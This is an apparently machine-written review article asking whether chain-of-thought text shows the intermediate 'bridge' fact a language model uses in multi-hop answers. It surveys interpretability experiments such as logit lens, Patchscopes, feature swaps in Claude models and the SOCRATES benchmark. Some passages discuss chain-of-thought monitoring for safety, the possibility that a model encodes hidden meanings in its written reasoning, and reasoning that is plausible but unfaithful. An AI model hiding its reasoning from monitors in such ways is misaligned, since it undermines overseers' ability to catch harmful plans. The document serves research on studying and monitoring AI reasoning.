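# Does chain-of-thought prompting reveal the intermediate facts a model actually uses in multi-hop answers?

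## What would it mean for a written chain of thought to reveal the fact in the middle?

A multi-hop question is one that requires linking two or more facts, and each link is a hop. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a language model has to complete. The first hop leads from the song "Imagine" to its performer, John Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon links the two hops but is named in neither the question nor the answer. Such an unnamed middle item is called the bridge entity, or bridge.

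Biran and colleagues write each fact as a source, a relation and a target, so the example consists of (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Any two facts make a two-hop question if the target of one is the source of the other. Such questions are easy to produce in bulk, and the group built 82,020 of them from Wikidata, a public database.

A model asked to reason step by step usually writes down the bridge, as in "John Lennon performed 'Imagine'. His spouse was Yoko Ono. So the answer is Yoko Ono." The mention of Lennon may record how the model reached its answer, but a model can also reach "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut, which goes from the question's words to the answer without using the bridge.

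Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate shortcuts with a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model might give that answer because Johansson's name and "United States" often occur together in its training text, or because the United States is a good guess for any question that asks for a country. Biran and colleagues screen for this by deleting part of the question. If a model still completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, they exclude the question for that model. They also mention that a network could treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and retrieve the answer in one step, which deletion would not detect.

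### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such text by including a few solved problems in the prompt with the working shown. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The sample solution first works out that the cans hold six balls, then adds five to get eleven. Given eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. The method has been a standard approach since then, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Reasoning models don't need the examples because their developers train them to reason at length before they answer.

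Wei and colleagues also called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", one that suggests how it might have reached an answer. In the same sentence, they added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

Two of their control experiments tested how the written reasoning affects accuracy. In one, the model replaced its reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning. So the content of the steps and their position before the answer both matter, at least on average and for arithmetic. But a benchmark average doesn't show whether a particular sentence about John Lennon caused the model to answer "Yoko Ono" in a particular case.

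### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer predicts one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers; the models in the study by Biran and colleagues have between 32 and 80. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running list at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The main components of a layer are attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads copy information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, always from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs work within a position. After the last layer, the stream at the final position gives a score for every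 possible next token. The numbers computed inside the network during this process are called its activations.

A silent answer is one the model gives at once, with no chain of thought. If a model completes the "Imagine" sentence this way, any step that identifies Lennon has to happen in the activations, perhaps at the position of the word "Imagine", and a later layer has to use the result to find his spouse. There is good evidence that this sometimes happens. But if the network identifies Lennon only in layer 25, it can't use knowledge of his marriage stored in layer 15, because that layer has already run.

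Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name re-enters the network as input, and every layer can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. It serves as working memory, and a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud on tasks the model could do without writing. Two hops are a short series, and if a model can do both without writing, Lennon's name in the text reflects propensity, and the argument from necessity doesn't show that the model used the name to reach its answer.

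The architecture doesn't guarantee that the model uses the written name either. When the model produces its answer, attention can reach that name, but it can also reach the original question and whatever the network computed while processing it.

### Four questions in one

The claim that the text "reveals" the bridge could mean at least four things. For each meaning, we can invent a model for which the claim is true in that sense and false in the other three.

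In the plainest sense, a chain of thought reveals the intermediate fact if the fact it states is correct, which anyone can check in an encyclopedia. A model could write "John Lennon" and still get "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut from the song title. The name would be correct, but the answer would have been the same whatever name the text contained, the network would not have used Lennon to find it, and the text would not mention the shortcut.

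Dependence means that the written bridge causes the final answer, so changing the bridge would change the answer. If the singer Bono replaced Lennon in the text, a dependent answer would become Ali Hewson, Bono's wife. Dependence would usually accompany some of the other properties, so an example of dependence alone has to be strange. Suppose a model has learned a private code in training, in which the written name "Bono" stands for Lennon. The model writes "Bono", decodes it and answers "Yoko Ono"; a different code name would have led to a different spouse. The answer depends on the text, even though the text is false as ordinarily read, differs from the intermediate inside the network and omits the code. Korbak and colleagues consider such hidden meanings conceivable, though they think that current models by default use the text much as people use language.

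A third question is whether the written bridge matches the intermediate that the model represents and uses internally. For example, an earlier remark by the user might mislead a model into identifying the performer as Bono while it processes the question. If the model then writes "Bono" and answers "Ali Hewson", drawing both from that internal identification, the written bridge matches the internal one exactly. This is true even though the bridge is wrong, the answer does not depend on the written text, and the text does not mention the user's remark.

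Completeness, finally, means that the chain of thought mentions everything that influenced the answer. A model could write that the performer was Bono, but that it will answer "Yoko Ono" anyway because her name is so strongly associated with the song. If that is true, and nothing else played a part, the text is complete, even though its bridge is false, had no effect on the answer, and matches nothing the network used. So many things influence an output that completeness is hard to imagine in practice. Researchers disagree about whether leaving something out makes a text unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness.

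People most often confuse dependence, where the answer depends on the written text, with match, where the text reflects the model's actual process. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that much of the research tests whether the answer is a function of the text alone and calls that property faithfulness. The text can reflect the model's process without this property, because the text and the answer can both report something the model had already worked out, as tends to happen with easy questions. The answer can also depend on the text through a hidden message instead of the stated argument, in which case the text doesn't reflect the process.

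### Three causal structures

These cases reflect three causal arrangements. In a chain, the question leads to the written bridge, and the written bridge leads to the answer. In the by-product arrangement, the question leads directly to the answer and the text is a side effect, so deleting it would not change the answer. In the third arrangement, both routes operate at once.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call these arrangements the causal chain, the common cause and the full connection. They describe a model in the causal chain as reasoning and one in the common cause as explaining, because it produces text to go with an answer it was already likely to give. To find out which arrangement applied, they corrupted the reasoning text and, separately, altered the instructions around the question, and checked whether accuracy changed.

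Results for a single model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, differed greatly by task. On GSM8K word problems, putting random digits in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74% to 2%. On the addition of long numbers, it cut accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but suggesting in the instructions that a wrong answer was correct lowered accuracy to 23%. Bao and colleagues therefore classed the word problems as a chain and the additions as a common cause. The causal structure, then, depends on the task as well as the model, so a structure found on one task can't be assumed to hold for the same model on others.

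Their scheme has a fourth type, isolation, in which neither the text nor the instructions affect the answer. They kept the underlying question fixed, so an answer that comes straight from the question can also be classed as isolation. In the "Imagine" example, isolation counts as the by-product arrangement, since Lennon's written name doesn't affect the answer.

The mixed arrangement is probably the normal one. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which extended the analysis to reasoning models, notes that every later token in a language model can depend on all the earlier ones, and concludes that actual behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. Mixtures are hard to test because, if the question's words and the written "John Lennon" would each be enough to produce "Yoko Ono", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. An experimenter who looks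 only at the final answer may then wrongly conclude that the removed part had no influence.

### A silent run is a different computation

Much of the evidence on multi-hop questions comes from silent answers, which models give without a chain of thought, and applying it to answers with a chain of thought requires a separate argument. When answering silently, the network has to get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono within one pass through its layers. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it only has to answer a one-hop question about Lennon's spouse, and it may do so with quite different activations. Proof that a model looks up Lennon when it answers silently therefore does not show that it relies on that lookup when his name is already written, nor does proof that an answer depends on the written name show what the model would have done silently.

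Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so if the prompts are identical up to the end of the question, the two runs have identical activations up to that point. If the model looks up Lennon at the word "Imagine", it does so in both runs, but the answer may use the result in only one of them.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) build their method in *Bypassing the Rationale* on the distinction. They record one run with reasoning text and one without, then transplant activations between them. They stress that better answers with a chain of thought do not show that the computation depends on the text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) treats silent and written reasoning as independent abilities that can add up. A model that silently takes two hops for every step it writes could cover twice as many hops in the same length of text as a model that takes one, but its text would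 leave out every other intermediate fact.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A reader cannot see any of this in the text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their worst case, a judge relies on a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

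In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, it answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either explanation might seem reasonable on its own, but comparing them shows that the model did not apply one stable rule to both questions.

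For the "Imagine" question, a plausible chain of thought is almost no evidence that the model used the bridge. "John Lennon" is the true bridge and any competent model can write it, so the text looks the same whether or not the model used that fact to reach the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This approach suits multi-hop questions because a model may use the bridge for one kind of fact and a shortcut for another.

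### Tools for telling them apart

Researchers can't observe the process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. A probe or lens reads which concept or word an activation represents, but doesn't show that the model uses it. A text edit changes the written reasoning and lets the model continue from the altered version. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the text short or inserted mistakes. In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run with those from another and observe the effect on the output.

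Each tool tests a different part of the question. A probe that finds Lennon at the word "Imagine" provides evidence about match, but doesn't show whether he played any part in the answer. A text edit tests dependence, but *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) notes that the answer may change merely because the model re-reads a transcript that is now inconsistent. Patching can connect match and dependence. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the experimenters use probes to locate a bridge inside the network, then replace that activation with one from a chain that started from a different entity. If the later entities and the final answer follow the replacement, the network was using what the probe had found.

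## Does a model look up the bridge internally when it writes nothing?

A model sometimes looks up the bridge internally without writing it down. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers replace the bridge inside the network and the model then gives the answer that matches the replacement. It is harder to say how often a model relies on the bridge in ordinary use, because it can look up the bridge for one question and skip it for the next, and it sometimes uses both methods to reach the same answer.

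### Reading the bridge off a layer

A transformer scores possible next tokens by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. A researcher can multiply an earlier layer's activation by the same matrix to see which tokens score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, turned it into a measurement of the latent bridge. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They took the activation at the last token of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and defined an entity recall score for each layer l:

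EntRec(l) = log softmax( LayerNorm(x_l) · W_U )[b]

Here x_l is the activation after layer l, LayerNorm is the rescaling the network applies before its final output, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, and b indexes the first token of the bridge's name. The result is the log probability that the model would give to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" if layer l were its last.

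A single score means little, so the researchers compared scores between pairs of prompts. If "Thriller" replaces "Superstition", the phrase no longer describes Stevie Wonder and his score should be lower. At the best layer, it was lower in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, 72% for the 13-billion version and 78% for the 70-billion version. Chance would give 50%. When they changed the relation instead, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", his score was lower in 63%, 64% and 76% of cases.

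For the second hop, they shifted the activation in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, x_l + α∇EntRec(x_l), and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness by the cross-entropy between the two sets of predictions, averaged over both directions, and counted a success if closeness began to rise as α increased from zero. At the best layer, this happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, against 50% by chance, so the larger models were better only at the first hop. For the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of cases, against 25% by chance.

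Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. When a prompt asked for the national anthem of a country identified by its president, both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of substitution. Other types of question showed almost no sign of a lookup.

This is weak evidence that the bridge produces the answer. The second test counts even a tiny shift in the right direction, including when the model would still name the wrong mother. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues say that the pathway they measured may not be the main one behind the output. They also examined only one layer at a time and one token of each name, so they may have missed lookups spread across several layers or tokens.

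### Two hops at two depths

Biran and colleagues looked for where in the network each hop takes place. They used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. In this method, the model itself describes an activation. They recorded the activation at the word "Imagine" and then ran the model on an unrelated prompt, which lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's activation with the recorded one and let the model continue writing. If it wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the activation had encoded him.

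When the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge at the end of the first hop in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer at the prompt's last token in 71% to 86%. The bridge usually became readable at an earlier layer than the answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the averages were layer 7.7 for the bridge and layer 16.9 for the answer. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, they were closer together, at 27.1 and 30.7.

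The result has to get from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt. To locate this transfer, the group blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine", seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model still gave the answer. Combining this test with two kinds of readout, they detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered cases, mostly in the middle layers.

They attribute many failures to the first hop finishing too late for the layers that could do the second. In four of the six models, the bridge did appear later on failed questions than on successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. They tested the idea more directly on questions where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and let the network continue from there, which gave it extra layers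 to finish the computation. This method, which they call back-patching, repaired between 32% and 66% of these failures.

That range is generous because it counts a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. Even a 32-layer model offers hundreds of combinations, so some repairs may be luck. The group doesn't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions. But nobody supplied the bridge or the answer from outside, so the network must have had most of the information it needed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes second-hop failures on unfamiliar material to a mismatch between the layers that represent a fact and those that use it in reasoning.

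### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) swapped the bridge inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the bridge is Texas, and Haiku's completion is "Austin".

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement model that imitates the network's MLPs with 30 million "features". Few features are active at any moment, and many represent something a person can recognise, such as Texas. The team traced which features influenced which and drew a graph of the steps to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name some capital, and these combined with the Texas features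 to promote "Austin".

The graph describes an imperfect imitation of Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by forcing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital directly made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

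For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This flip to target is much stronger evidence than the loss of "Austin" alone, because crude damage to the network might remove "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the team had inserted. Other replacements worked too, although those that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

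The graph also shows some Dallas features promoting "Austin" directly, without going through Texas, so Haiku uses both routes at once. The swap shows that the route through Texas can override the direct one when experimenters intervene on it strongly, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated.

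"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published cases are the successes. The Dallas example shows that a commercial model can look up a bridge silently and use it, but it is weak evidence of how common that is.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran swaps on a larger scale, using newer Claude models and a new way of reading activations. The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes words in the same way as the last layer, which is a poor assumption early in the network. The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for the difference. For each layer, the team measured how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same position and at all later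 ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 varied prompts to get a matrix J_l. The readout for an activation h is

lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_l h) )

If J_l left the activation unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. On a single prompt, an activation might promote a word for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes these effects and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A word can therefore appear in the lens without ever appearing in the output.

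One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space, so the team could measure how much "spider" and how much "ant" an activation contained and swap the two amounts without changing anything else. The model's top answer then changed from 8 to 6.

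They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each bridge with a random member of the same category. The answer implied by the new bridge became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers 8 and 6 directly, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the number 8, it would bypass any reasoning about legs, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

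A failed swap is hard to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut, or it may have held the bridge in a form the lens doesn't capture, since each lens direction stands for a single token and many names have several. In a related experiment, the team swapped countries, animals, months and number words in simple one-step questions. Countries were the easiest to swap and number words were among the hardest, but the team couldn't tell whether the model handles small numbers by other means or just encodes them differently. The 70% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude uses a bridge.

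The swaps also extend to pictures. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a test in which a model that processes both images and text was asked 40 multi-hop questions about national flags. Shown a Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the activations related to the country were changed, it answered "Athens, Attica".

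### What fails without the bridge's workspace

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the part of an activation that a few lens directions can express. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's information that is available to many processes at once.

To test what the J-space does, researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the test would target its reasoning rather than its ability to say the answer. Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all of the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers.

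The model still did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammaticality, finding answers in a given passage and answering multiple-choice questions. Its performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and a simple cipher dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. It also did worse on factual questions without answer options, so silently looking up a bridge isn't the only task that depends on this space.

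On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic problems, the damage was much smaller when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The team interprets this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This fits the idea that a written bridge replaces a latent one, though the result is an average across arithmetic problems.

### Questions that skip the bridge

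Researchers testing whether a model looks up the bridge internally usually first discard questions with an obvious shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues did this for SOCRATES, which tests how accurately models answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept questions with and without shortcuts and compared the activations.

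The researchers put a question in the shortcut set if the model still answered it correctly after they reworded it or masked parts of it. The latent-reasoning set contained the remaining questions for which the model knew the individual facts and its chain of thought named the expected bridge. LLaMA 2 7B had 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent-reasoning questions. Shortcut questions outnumbered latent-reasoning questions for all eight models, including a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had 1,930 shortcut questions and 523 latent-reasoning questions.

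These counts overstate what we know about shortcuts. More than half of LLaMA 2 7B's 4,728 two-hop questions fell into neither set. The masking test also only shows that the model can answer without part of the question. Given the whole question, the model may still look up the bridge, as Haiku did with Texas even though a direct route to Austin was also available.

The activations differed sharply between the two sets, though. The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject, such as "Machu Picchu", and measured what share of the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the bridge. In LLaMA 2 7B, the share was 58% for latent reasoning and 5% for shortcuts. For passages about the answer, the shares were similar, at 38% and 35%. When the question asks which language people speak in Machu Picchu's country, the top tokens include "Peru". When the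 question asks for the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, the published sample of top tokens includes "Seine" and "Lyon" but not "France".

They also tested whether the model uses the bridge, by lowering the scores of bridge-related tokens and converting the altered scores back into an activation. This made the model less likely to give the right answer, although the effect was weaker in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. They also trained LLaMA 2 7B further on material in which the subject and the answer occurred together more often. On the latent-reasoning questions, the share of bridge-related tokens then fell from 58% to 27%, while the share for the answer hardly changed. It seems that further training can replace a lookup with a shortcut.

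Yang, Sun and colleagues used these shares to build a classifier, the attribute rate ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the bridge's share to the answer's share. A positive value indicates latent reasoning. The classifier agrees with their labels about 90% of the time, but they inferred those labels from the model's behaviour, and the latent-reasoning label depends partly on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not correspond to the internal process. The classifier therefore can't independently test whether the two correspond.

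### Answers that appear before the bridge

If the network computes the answer from the bridge, it must represent the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops, and found that this order breaks down in longer chains.

With two hops, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge became readable at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token at layer 10.1. With four hops, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge, which became readable at layer 5.6. At the last token of these four-hop questions, the answer and bridges became readable in reverse order: the answer at layer 4.2, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

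Liu and colleagues explain this as probabilistic recall and extraction. On their account, the MLPs in early layers recall many associated facts at once, some triggered by the subject and others by the accumulated wording of the question. These facts can include the answer, or good candidates for it, before the network has worked through the links. Attention in deeper layers then selects the relevant facts. The sequence that others found in two-hop questions would be the most probable path through these facts, and an answer that appears early would be a candidate recalled by association.

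To test whether the hunch matters, they added noise to the subject, recorded the corrupted activations and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last tokens harmed the answer more than corrupting the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the stronger model, corrupting the subject did far more harm. So the weaker model seems to have relied more on hunches.

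The group admits that its hunch is unconfirmed, and it tested only these two fairly small models. Patchscopes may also obscure the order, because the model runs through more layers after the transplant before it writes anything, so an entity it names could be one it worked out during the readout. Biran and colleagues had expected longer questions to involve mechanisms similar to those for two-hop questions. Despite these limits, the reversed order in Llama 3 gives good reason to doubt that they always do.

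### Training a model to hop silently

Outsiders don't know which facts, or combinations of facts, were in a commercial model's training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2 networks from scratch on invented facts, such as who is whose instructor. The training data contained all the individual facts and some multi-hop questions. The test questions combined the facts in ways the networks hadn't seen.

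The networks learned to answer without writing intermediate steps, but they needed many more training questions for each hop beyond the second. In the larger of two artificial worlds, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy on two-hop questions. Three hops took ten times as many and four hops took a hundred times as many, mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations multiplies with every hop. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Teaching the easier questions first also cut the number needed for four hops, from a hundred times the original 20,000 to five times.

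Yao and colleagues then looked inside a network that had mastered four-hop questions. Probes could read all the bridges at the last token of the prompt. To see whether the network relied on them, the researchers patched in activations from other questions that differed only in the entity at one hop. Changing the first bridge had its strongest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later entities mattered in deeper layers.

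Liu and colleagues did not find this orderly sequence in pretrained models. A likely reason for the difference is that a model trained on the internet can guess a probable answer to a four-hop question from the words in it. Invented facts don't allow such guesses, because each person's instructors and teachers were drawn at random.

Yao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, some sets of relations require at least k/(8pdH) layers for k hops, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the network and H its number of attention heads. One assumption is that where the network attends doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound implies that longer chains eventually need more layers if the network's width is fixed. But for any realistic width it is far below one layer at four hops, so we can't use it to work out how many hops a particular model can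 manage.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to commercial models. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) makes a similar point about "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise after much more training. Grokking is one proposed origin of silent multi-hop reasoning, but most of the evidence for it comes from toy models with synthetic tasks.

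### Why a readable bridge may not be a used one

A model that has just read "Imagine" may well represent John Lennon whatever the question is, because his name helps predict text about the song. A probe that finds him there may have found only this association. Biran and colleagues' results for Pythia 6.9B illustrate the problem, since they could decode the bridge in 75% of the cases that the model answered correctly and in 78% of those that it got wrong.

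Even when the answer is right and the bridge is present, much of what a probe detects may not affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of bridges without their lens, by averaging activations over various prompts that hint at the same bridge. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space, which held 10% to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the J-space part for that of another bridge changed the answer to the one implied by the new bridge 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the J-space part was held at its original values. An ordinary probe could therefore detect the bridge in the remainder without identifying what drives the answer.

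A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens, so an empty readout is poor evidence that it did without a fact. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it had written. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task. They did appear when the team asked for the length of a line, and swapping them then changed the reply.

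The same team's experiments with short passages that don't name their language provide the clearest case of a readable but unused concept. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens, and the team swapped it for "French". The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all of these tasks, but the swap had little effect on continuing the text or detecting the foreign sentence.

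## How well do models answer without writing the bridge, and what does writing it add?

Whether a written bridge matters to an answer depends partly on whether the model can answer without it. If a model gets the "Imagine" question wrong whenever it has to answer at once, but right whenever it first writes "John Lennon", the text must be contributing something, because nothing else differs between the two runs. If the model is right either way, the text may be redundant.

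This necessity argument also gives a lower bound on how often a model needed the text across a set of questions. If the model answers a share c of them correctly with a chain of thought and a share s correctly without one, then the text turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least a share c − s of the questions.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain why this gap matters for AI safety. Linking two facts is very basic reasoning. If models couldn't do it without writing out the steps, they probably couldn't work through anything complicated enough to cause serious harm without writing it out either, and people could hope to catch such plans in the text.

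If a model answers correctly only when it writes a chain of thought, the text contributes something, but the name of the bridge may not be what helps. A chain of thought also restates the question, brings in related facts and gives the model more tokens to compute on. Success without a chain of thought is even harder to interpret, because a model that can find Yoko Ono without writing Lennon's name may still use the name when it is written. Both results also depend on the prompt, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

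Another reason for caution applies to models that developers haven't trained to reason at length. Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressure to look helpful and harmless shapes such a model's written reasoning as well as the rest of its output. The model might name a bridge simply because good explanations usually contain one.

### What the best models of 2024 could do silently

The most careful early test of how well models answer without writing the bridge is SOCRATES, a dataset that Yang, Kassner and colleagues released in November 2024. They wanted questions for which a model could know both facts but was unlikely to have seen the subject and the answer together. They generated about 100,000 candidates from Wikidata and removed those open to shortcuts.

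The subject's name sometimes reveals the bridge. The University of Washington is obviously in the United States, so the researchers asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone. If either succeeded, they dropped the question. They also dropped questions whose answer is connected to the subject in a simpler way. The question about the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year fails this check because the answer, the United States, is also her country of birth.

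The largest filter searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removed a question if any name for its subject appeared in the same document as any name for its answer. Most of the remaining questions had a year as the bridge. Even after the researchers removed some of these, year-bridge questions made up about 96% of the final 7,232.

Yang and colleagues scored a model only on questions where it got both single facts right when asked about them separately. They excluded a question if the model could still answer it with the subject deleted, if the model listed several candidates, or if it wrote the bridge first despite being told only to fill in the blank. On a comparison set without these safeguards, models scored about three times as high.

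Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of bridge. When the bridge was a country, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they answered only 5.7% and 6.7% correctly. To check the country result, the researchers removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in Google's search results. Across the five models with enough questions left, accuracy without writing the bridge fell by only 3% in relative terms. The researchers speculate that training text more often combines facts about countries, which would give models practice in linking them.

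GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all questions correctly with a chain of thought and 7.6% without one. The kind of bridge made much less difference with a chain of thought than without. By the bound above, the text was decisive for roughly 85% of the questions, but that figure mostly reflects questions about years. When the bridge was a country, GPT-4o did so well without a chain of thought that the bound can't exceed 16%. So the necessity argument is strong for questions about years and weak for those with a country as the bridge, even within a single model and test.

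Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could get the benefit of chain-of-thought without writing it out. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step but "only internally", and hinted that it should work out the subject's birth year and use it. It scored 6.1%, no better than before, so these instructions did not replace written reasoning.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with a chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge in 96.0% of cases, even though the test included only questions for which it could name the bridge when asked directly. We would expect this if the answer follows the written bridge, but it is still a correlation. A mistaken identification inside the network could have produced both the wrong name and the wrong answer.

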